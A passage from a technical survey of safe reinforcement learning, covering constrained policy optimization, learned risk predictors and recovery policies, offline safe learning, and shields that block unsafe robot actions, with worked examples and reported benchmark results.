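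Later work improved the bounds. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) reduced both strong regret and strong violation to order √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average per episode. FlexDOME, the algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), trains against a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as the agent gains experience. Its total violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, but its reward regret rises to order K^(5/6). The constant can also be huge, because the proof allows the worst possible violation in every episode of an initial phase, and its bound on the length of that phase grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode.

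Lu and colleagues focus on guarantees for the final policy. To halve the error in its reward and cost, their simplest algorithm needs at most about 11 times as many policy updates. The corresponding limit is about 1,000 times for Müller and colleagues' method, which applies to episodes of fixed length. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that a guarantee for the final policy does not cover the policies tried during training. All these theorems concern problems with finitely many states or with simple policies, and none covers training a large neural network to walk.

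### Limiting each step: Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) tries to keep every policy during training within the limit. Its starting point is the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which measures how much more total cost the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy there. An exact formula gives the cost of a new policy π′ from the advantages of the current policy π:

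J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states the new policy would visit and the actions it would take. The algorithm has no data from the new policy yet, so it uses the states the current policy visited. This estimate has the right value and slope at the current policy but becomes less accurate as the two policies move apart. CPO therefore also limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

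Each update then goes as follows:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the cost and the advantages from the recorded data.
2. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose divergence from the current policy is at most δ. To make this tractable for a network with thousands of parameters, it replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one.
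3. It solves this simpler problem with a multiplier that it computes afresh each time. The price has no memory of earlier violations, so it does not need to build up over many updates.
4. If no policy within reach meets the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.
5. It checks the proposed step against the original estimates and shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable.

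If the algorithm solved the problem in step 2 exactly, the cost of the next policy would satisfy:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound does not accumulate across updates, because each update applies the limit d again.

For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, however, the extra term is about 1,400. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even for a robot that violates the requirement at every step. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at these settings. Reducing the extra term to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow. The bound also does not account for the practical algorithm's approximations and finite samples. "Constrained Policy Optimization" adds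 a safety factor by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

The experiments are better evidence for CPO than the bound is. The researchers trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. They also trained the first two to gather apples while avoiding bombs. They plotted cost throughout training, averaged over five or ten runs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. A primal-dual method usually ended up within the limit but exceeded it along the way. When it trained the four-legged robot, the cost rose sharply around iteration 350, because the robot had learned to run and the penalty weight was too low for the new behaviour. Starting the penalty weight at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could sharply reduce reward.

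Later variants change how the algorithm computes the step. Projection methods first update the policy to improve the reward, then move it to the nearest policy that meets the limit. First-order methods avoid the second-order calculation, which requires a lot of computation. A third approach adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost nears the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that this approach typically has to start from a policy that is already safe, which a robot with random initial behaviour may not have.

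### What the comparisons found

CPO's advantage did not carry over to Safety Gym. In Ray and colleagues' 2019 comparison, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, according to Stooke and colleagues. Sootla and colleagues later compared several methods on Safety Gym's Car Goal task, where a simulated car drives to a series of targets among hazards. Their *Sauté RL* results include costs per episode from the training data:

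| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method lowered the mean cost by only about 16% compared with no constraint. PID control had a lower mean but the highest 99th percentile. All three methods limit only the average cost, so they do not directly reduce the upper percentiles. Even after considerable tuning, Sootla and colleagues saw no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, so the earlier gains may not apply widely. The last row shows their own method.

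Zuo and colleagues also counted violations during learning, on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. They designed the problems so that reward and safety conflicted, and averaged the results over five runs. FlexDOME's total violation levelled off, while the totals for an ordinary primal-dual method and a recent competitor kept growing. Removing the entropy bonus and the pull on λ brought the oscillations back. To make learning fast enough, they multiplied the theoretical safety margin by 10⁻⁵, so the guarantee does not apply to the version they tested. That version's good results suggest that the theoretical margin is far larger than necessary.

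The diabetes benchmark by Kwon and colleagues measures safety after training for eight algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian method. In its tests, policies that met their limits in training often broke them on new patients.

### The same scheme in language models

Developers of language models have used the same multiplier update. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one model to predict a reward from the helpfulness judgements and another to predict a cost from the harmlessness judgements, and adjusted λ while fine-tuning a language model with seven billion parameters. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to test prompts, measured on finished models, had fallen from 53% to about 2.5%. The limit applied to the average cost over all prompts, so very harmless answers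 to some prompts could offset harmful answers to others. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) prevented this by penalising the excess cost on each prompt separately. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the source of the earlier lava example, adds a multiplier to a newer algorithm, common in language model training, that scores each answer against others to the same prompt.

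## Predicting violations before they happen

Training under a cost limit changes a policy in response to costs the robot has already incurred. Before the robot acts, a risk predictor estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later violation. This estimate has to come early because a crash can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anything.

### Irrecoverable states

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If an obstacle is 30 m ahead and the car can't steer around it, full braking only reduces the speed at impact to 10 m/s. The crash comes two seconds later, and the cost is zero until then, although no action can prevent it.

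*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. For environments with randomness, the paper suggests a graded version, in which a state is irrecoverable at level p if even the safest policy has a probability of at least p of leading to a violation.

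Designers can usually say which states are violations. But they would need to know exactly how the system moves to list the irrecoverable states, from which a violation can no longer be avoided. For example, a car that needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s needs 40 m from 20 m/s under the same braking, so a 30 m gap to an obstacle is enough only at the lower speed. The agent therefore has to learn which states are irrecoverable.

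### Learning the risk of an action

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a neural network to predict risk from past failures. They call it a safety critic. Let c(s) be 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and let each episode end at its first violation. The network estimates:

Q_C(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γᵣ · E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for risk. The risk is 1 for a violation, and in any other state it is the discounted average of the risk one step later. With γᵣ = 1, Q_C would be the probability that the current policy ever causes a violation. With a smaller γᵣ, a violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead has the value γᵣᵏ.

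For each recorded step, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side from the network's current prediction for the next step, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. States just before a crash get high values first, and the high values then spread to earlier states. These values give advance warning of a crash, which a classifier that only labelled the present state as safe or unsafe would not provide.

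The robot may take an action only if its predicted risk, Q_C(s, a), is no greater than a threshold ε. Srinivasan and colleagues draw several actions from the policy, discard those above the threshold and choose among the rest. If none is left, the robot takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

The threshold and the discount factor γᵣ together determine how early the warning comes. Suppose the car makes ten decisions per second and is 40 m from the obstacle. If it delays braking by one step, it will crash about 32 steps later even if it then brakes fully. With a threshold of 0.2, the rule blocks the delay only if γᵣ is above about 0.95. With γᵣ = 0.65, the rule would block an action that makes a crash certain three steps later (0.65³ ≈ 0.27) but not four (0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18). However, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that when γᵣ was too high, large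 risk values spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The prediction also depends on which policy chooses the later actions. In data from an early, unskilled policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because of what the robot did afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the predictor on data from a policy that already keeps predicted risk below the threshold. During this training, the policy picks actions with risk just below the threshold, which gives the predictor more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

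The robots first learn an easier task in a place where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. In the second phase, they learn the real task while the predictor restricts them. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. In the second phase it fell about 5% of the time, compared with about three times as often without the predictor. These figures exclude falls in the first phase. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with the predictor, but also did worse at the task.

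In another test, similar to the two-route example, an agent that stumbled at random could cross a narrow bridge between lava pits or take a longer way round. It took the long way with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. In the two-route room, a threshold of 0.05 on undiscounted risk would block the short route. The robot would earn 6 per crossing instead of the 7.78 possible under an average limit, but no crossing would carry more than a 1% risk.

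Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered policy keeps its discounted probability of failure within ε throughout the second phase, but the proof needs four assumptions:

- The predictor is exact for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- The first phase covered all the states and actions that occur in the second.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
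- Every state that is not a failure offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The last assumption rules out the braking car, because in the instant before impact every action leads to the crash.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) uses the same kind of predictor with two policies. A task policy maximises reward without regard to safety, and a recovery policy minimises predicted risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and if its predicted risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

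Before this training starts, the predictor and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations that the researchers caused on purpose. The recordings do not have to show how to do the task. In navigation tasks, the researchers steered the robot into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. In another task, a simulated gripper had to lift one block without toppling the others. The researchers guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Of the 20,000 recorded steps, 363 contained a violation.

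When the recovery policy takes over, the robot does not carry out the action the task policy proposed, so the task policy could learn the wrong lesson from the result. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as if the robot had taken the proposed action. This teaches the task policy that proposing a risky action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

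The Recovery RL paper scores each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to use camera images to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, it scored about three times better over three runs. The score measures efficiency but doesn't limit the number of violations, since 1,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 100 successes with 10.

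Performance dropped sharply without the recorded violations. It dropped much less when the predictor and recovery policy stopped learning during training. For the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, and only about 18 of those would include a violation at the original rate.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block task, the recovery policy was in control for at least 95% of violations. The predictor had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the predictor had missed all of them.

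### Imagining crashes in a learned model

A robot with a model of its own motion can simulate what might happen next and check for crashes. Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), by Thomas and colleagues, learns such a model from the robot's experience. It simulates ten steps of the current policy from recorded states, then trains the policy on both the simulated and real data. The simulations are short because each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate.

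In the mathematical version, a robot that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. The penalty C must be large enough that an unsafe action never looks worthwhile. Suppose that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the robot can at best earn r_max for H steps and then −C forever. After a safe action, it can stay safe and earn at least r_min forever. The safe action always has the higher value if:

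C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, full braking stops it within four seconds, so any unavoidable crash happens within H = 40 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.49. Applying that penalty at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of about 49, roughly half the largest possible return. If H were 500, the equivalent single penalty would be about 15,000.

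The designer can calculate this penalty in advance, whereas the fixed penalties had to be found by trial and error. The calculation works because the aim is zero violations in an environment without randomness, where a safe action has no risk. If every action has some risk, the formula does not apply. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to such cases but do not test it.

The safety theorem for a learned model also requires the model to output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the robot to plan for the worst state in that set. At least one action must have a worst-case value no lower than that of earning r_min forever. Far from the recorded states, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, so the theorem would give no safety guarantee there.

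The tested algorithm departs from the theorem. It uses several neural networks as its model, with no guarantee that their predictions include the true next state. It also averages over the predictions instead of planning for the worst one, because worst-case planning seemed to make the robot too cautious to explore.

On four simulated running robots, SMBPO earned similar or better rewards than Recovery RL and Srinivasan and colleagues' method, with far fewer violations. Part of this advantage may arise because SMBPO is given the designer's definition of unsafe states and can use it to recognise a fall in a simulated future, while the other two methods learn about falls from examples. The comparison also used the version of Recovery RL without a model of motion, which had done worse at handling blocks than the version with one.

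### Learning from recordings alone

An agent that learns only from recordings cannot test an uncertain prediction by trying the action. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) considers recordings from two policies, one safe with low reward and one unsafe with high reward. A policy that stays close to all the data copies some unsafe behaviour, while training only on the safe data leaves out the high-reward examples.

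Their method treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. One network learns what the recorded actions look like and flags those that don't fit. The algorithm then raises the predicted total cost of the flagged actions above the limit d. When it estimates future reward, it counts only actions whose predicted cost is within the limit:

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ 1(Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ d) · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q is the predicted reward and Q_C is the predicted total cost. The factor 1(…) treats an action as having zero reward if its predicted total cost is over the limit. This discourages such actions only because rewards in this setting are never negative.

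Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using two million recorded steps per robot, half from each policy. The cost was joint torque, which wears out motors, so these tests provide little evidence about sudden accidents. The method earned more reward than the alternatives while keeping the cost within the limit. The cost was sometimes well below the limit because the network had mistakenly flagged some familiar actions.

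The theory covers unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but a deployed robot can also reach unrecorded states. More recent work combines similar predictions with sequence models. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than earlier methods on 38 tasks, and its policy can adapt to a new cost limit without retraining. The baselines for Safe Skill Planning include Recovery RL, SMBPO and Xu and colleagues' method.

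### When the recordings contain almost no failures

People who record a robot usually stop it before it crashes. The last recorded state is then labeled safe, though it may be irrecoverable, like that of the car 30 m from the obstacle. Zhang and Guo similarly point out that a decision that caused no accident in a recorded demonstration may still lead to one later.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a written description of the danger. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

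1. It trains seven models of the robot's motion on the safe recordings and keeps the best five.
2. A language model receives a description of the safety rule and the sensor readings, and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask it to label near misses as unsafe too.
3. PROCO tests the program on 100 known violations, all of which it must catch, and on the safe recordings, of which it should flag 10% to 30%. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
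4. From recorded states, PROCO simulates one step with some random noise and keeps the cases that end in a flagged state.
5. An existing offline method uses these simulated failures to learn which states are irrecoverable.

In one task, the robot had to stay more than 0.3 m from hazards. The first program used that distance as its threshold and flagged 2% of the safe recordings. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40%, and the third used 0.45 m. The extra distance compensates for errors in the motion models. If the program flags states near a collision, the models need to predict only one step ahead to detect danger.

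Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline methods, called FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks after removing all violations from the training data:

| Method | Tasks judged safe | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recordings | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
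| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |

The first row shows that copying recordings that contain no violations still produces violations. PROCO made all three methods much safer on average, but it cut their rewards by half or more. A policy can also count as safe with a cost of 10 per episode, because the table divides costs by 10 and a task passes at 1 or below, even though the stated aim is zero.

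Without testing and rewriting the program, the average cost of FISOR with PROCO was 1.45 instead of 0.60. Simulating more steps made navigation less safe because the motion models were less accurate there.

Adding PROCO can make a policy less safe, although Xue and colleagues argue from a theorem that it cannot, however poor the motion models are. In their own tests on a task where a two-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. The theorem covers estimates of danger in recorded states, but the actual cost also depends on where the policy takes the robot.

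### Errors where the agent has not been

A predictor is least reliable in situations missing from its data, and an agent seeking reward can learn to choose the actions the predictor misjudges. Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions, ten of them dangerous, and the predictor blocks nine of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. It is right about 99% of the actions, but one of the 91 it permits is dangerous. If that action earns the most reward, perhaps because it cuts a corner, the policy will learn to choose it every time, and the predictor will fail to prevent an accident.

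Experience corrects underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates. When the predicted risk is too low, the robot takes the action, and the predictor learns from the resulting violation. An overestimate can lead the threshold to block a safe action, so the robot gets no direct evidence that the action was safe. Excess caution can therefore persist, and Srinivasan and colleagues suspect that the hand that turned the cube was too cautious. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot correct either kind of error before deployment.

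Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous, as Xu and colleagues do with actions, catches some dangers that would otherwise be missed, but it reduces reward. It also gives little help in choosing an action once the robot is in an unfamiliar state, where every action may be unfamiliar. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

PROCO needs far fewer recorded failures, but it depends on the written description and on what the sensors measure. In the speed-limit task, the sensors measured the robot's speed only at the end of each step, so the robot could exceed the limit mid-step without the data showing it. The problem was revealed by a set of 100 known violations. The first program, with a 5% margin, missed two of them, and the language model had to widen the margin to 15%. PROCO cannot identify a hazard before the robot encounters it if the hazard is missing from the description,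 the recordings and the examples.

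## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield checks actions before the robot carries them out and blocks the unsafe ones. Srinivasan and colleagues' thresholds on predicted risk are a simple kind of shield, but they depend on a network trained on past failures. In the original shield design, engineers compute it from a model of the environment before training starts, so the robot does not have to fall to learn which actions to avoid.

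### Computing the safe actions in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Its algorithm needs a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. The specification states precisely what must never happen and can involve time, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The model can omit probabilities and any detail irrelevant to safety, but it must include every outcome possible in the real environment.

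The algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks the worst outcome the model allows. The agent loses if the specification is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay inside this region.

For example, suppose a robot moves on this grid, one cell at a time:

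| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | dry | ice | ice | stairwell |
| **B** | dry | dry | dry | dry |

Every move from a dry cell works. On ice, any move may fail, and the robot then slides one cell to the right. The algorithm works backwards from the stairwell:

1. It marks A4 as lost.
2. It marks A3, because the robot may slide from there into A4 whatever it does.
3. It marks A2, because the robot may slide from there into A3.
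4. It checks the other cells. From A1 the robot can move down to B1, and every cell in row B also has a move that avoids the marked cells. There is nothing more to mark, so the algorithm stops.

The winning region is A1 and the whole of row B, which gives this shield:

| Cell | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | down | right |
| B1 | up, right | none |
| B2 | left, right | up |
| B3 | left, right | up |
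| B4 | left | up |

The shield blocks the robot from entering A2, although the robot would have to slide twice in a row to fall from there. It would block the move even if a slide happened only once in a million steps.

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre water tank that must never fill up or run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could take it from 94 to 100. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

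A shielded agent cannot violate the specification during training or deployment, however badly it has learned, as long as the real environment does only what the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. For every blocked action, some environment that fits the model could lead to a later violation whatever the agent did next. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the model excludes. Such cases count as wins for the agent in the game, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

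### Filtering the menu or correcting the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. In cell B2, the robot would choose between left and right. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the robot in B2 proposes moving up, it might move left instead.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that pre-shielding is easy to add when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

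Post-shielding makes it hard to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Recovery RL's relabelling takes the second approach. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot took.

The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a test on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path.

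Blocking actions can interfere with learning even when the shield classifies every action correctly as safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, point out that many algorithms update the policy as if it had produced the robot's actions directly. A shield changes the distribution of those actions, so the agent may settle on a suboptimal policy.

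### Allowing some risk

Suppose each move on the ice has a 10% chance of ending in a slide. From A3, the lowest possible risk of falling down the stairs is then 10%. From A2 it is 1%, because the robot would have to slide twice to fall. A probabilistic shield uses these probabilities instead of assuming the worst outcome.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield with an absolute risk threshold, ε. It allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk at or below ε by acting as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation usually covers a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny repeated risk eventually leads to a violation. With ε = 5%, the robot may step onto A2 but may not move from there to A3. If it slides into A3 anyway, every action has a risk of at least 10%, so the shield needs a fallback, such as choosing the safest action.

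Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if:

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5, the robot may take any action with up to twice the lowest possible risk, so at least one action is always allowed. But if some action has no risk, the rule blocks every risky action for any δ above zero. Then the robot in B2 could never step onto the ice, just as with the worst-case shield.

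In the two-route example, an absolute threshold of 5% blocks the short route, as the same threshold on predicted risk did, so the robot earns 6 instead of 7.78. The relative rule allows the short route on every crossing if δ is at most 0.1, and the robot may then fall 10% of the time. The best policy takes the short route on 4/9 of crossings, but neither rule can produce it because neither accounts for how often the robot takes an action.

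These shields also fail to limit the total risk of a sequence. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions, each offering a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The chance of failure over the whole sequence is supposed to stay within 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every decision because the agent could act safely from then on. An agent that takes it every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

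Even without a guarantee, the shield can help a great deal. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the arcade game Pac-Man, using models of the ghosts learned by watching them in small mazes. Over 300 training episodes, the agent won this often:

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
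| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. It still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340.

### A risk allowance that the agent can divide

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues recover the best policy by adding a risk allowance q to the state. This is the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still accept from its current position. It starts at the limit set by the designer. At each step, the agent chooses a mixture of actions and also an allowance q′ for every state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

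Σ P(s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′

Here P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ under the chosen mixture, and β(s′) is the lowest possible probability of a violation from s′. The first condition means that the agent cannot allocate more risk to the next states than it has available. The second means that it cannot assign a state less risk than the minimum achievable from there. A violation has β = 1, so the full probability of an immediate violation counts toward the allocated risk.

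In the two-route example, the robot starts with q = 0.05. It either falls, which needs an allowance of 1, or arrives, which needs none. The first condition therefore limits the chance of a fall to 0.05, as the original cost limit did, so the robot can again take the short route on 4/9 of crossings and earn 7.78.

The allowance also carries over between decisions. Suppose the robot must cross two such rooms with a total risk of at most 5%. If it takes the long route in the first, then 0.01 + 0.99q′ ≤ 0.05, so it can enter the second with an allowance of about 4.04% and take the short route there with a probability of up to 34%. If the first room led to several others, the robot could save more of its allowance for those where taking a risk gains the most reward. Sootla and colleagues' method does not allow this choice, because its remaining budget simply falls as costs occur.

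Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that meets these conditions and chooses its actions based on the state and allowance keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. This includes the policies the agent tries during training. If the values of β are exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies. In practice, the algorithm slightly overestimates β, so its errors make the robot more cautious. The reward lost to this caution shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

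The designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a video-streaming buffer, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training and testing. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the shortest path led through lava. CPO and a Lagrangian method appeared to learn the constraint but earned less reward.

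### Replacing the model with a learned critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends this idea to environments without a known model. Its method, ProSh, trains a critic to estimate the lowest expected total cost possible after each action, and a backup policy that takes the action with the lowest estimate. The allowance is now a budget of expected cost, which starts at the cost limit d.

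At each step, the policy proposes a mixture of actions with a budget for each. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action. If the average budget then exceeds what the robot has left, the shield mixes in the backup action just often enough to bring the average within that limit.

Suppose the policy in the two-route example always proposes the short route and the critic is exact. The shield has to replace a share w of these choices with the long route:

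0.10(1 − w) + 0.01w = 0.05

This gives w = 5/9, so the robot takes the short route on 4/9 of crossings, the optimal share. But if the critic estimates the short route's probability of a fall at 0.06 instead of 0.10, w drops to 1/5. The robot then takes the short route on 80% of crossings and falls on 8.2% of all crossings.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on the damage that such errors can do. If Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, then under ProSh:

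expected cost ≤ d + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The starting budget must also be large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest possible cost. With γ = 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ, so for a cost limit of 10, a critic error Δ of 0.05 doubles the permitted cost. A designer who knew Δ could compensate with a smaller starting budget, but Δ is hard to know for a neural network because it includes errors in states the robot has never visited. The critic is also least accurate early in training. The proof that ProSh can come close to the best reward covers only environments without randomness.

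ProSh did better in experiments than this bound suggests. On two simulated running robots, its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training, and on two tasks that involved driving in circles, it did so after a few steps. On two harder tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, its average cost was mostly within the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. ProSh also got less reward than CPO on those two tasks. Only a version of Sootla and colleagues' remaining-budget method stayed safe on them, and it got almost no reward.

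### What a shield can and cannot guarantee

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with one that is already safe. The worst-case shield does both when the permitted risk is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit on risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can do both.

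The proof uses a small example. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a red room or a blue room. Each room has a safe door and a door that always leads to a fall, and the limit on the probability of a fall is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous door in only one room, whether red or blue, is safe under this limit. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore allow the dangerous door in both rooms. However, this also allows a policy that takes the dangerous door in both rooms, and a robot following it always falls. The shield has information only about the robot's current room, so it cannot distinguish this policy from the safe ones.

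Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring more information from the agent. Before the coin toss, the agent must divide its risk allowance between the rooms, for example 100% for red and 0% for blue. The shield can then enforce that division.

Heck and colleagues look for good compromises without such a declaration. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield could not observe it. It never interferes with a safe policy but can allow an unsafe one. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those unobserved choices, which guarantees safety. In their tests, however, it allowed no more actions than the worst-case shield.

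A third type, the saturated shield, is safe but cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the dangerous door only in the red room. Heck and colleagues prove that such shields always exist and build approximations step by step. They start with the worst-case shield, go through the situations and choices in the agent's records, and allow each choice in its situation if the total risk stays within the limit. A shield can also be expanded while the robot is in use, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it might allow the dangerous door in whichever room the robot entered.

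These are their results for a delivery drone with a risk limit of 20%, flown by an agent that ignored safety:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed margin above the lowest risk | 24% | 100% |
| Built from records | 20% | 66% |
| Built during use | 16% | 54% |

The fixed-margin shield had no effect here, while the two new shields met the limit and blocked far fewer actions than the worst-case shield. This advantage depended on the agent, and when the drone chose its actions at random, the new shields allowed no more actions than the worst-case shield. All of these shields require a known model.

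### Making unsafe actions less likely

Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield changes the probabilities of actions instead of blocking them. If π is the original policy, the shielded policy is:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ P(safe|s, a′) · π(a′|s)

The sum covers all available actions a′. Actions safer than the policy's average become more likely, and more dangerous ones become less likely.

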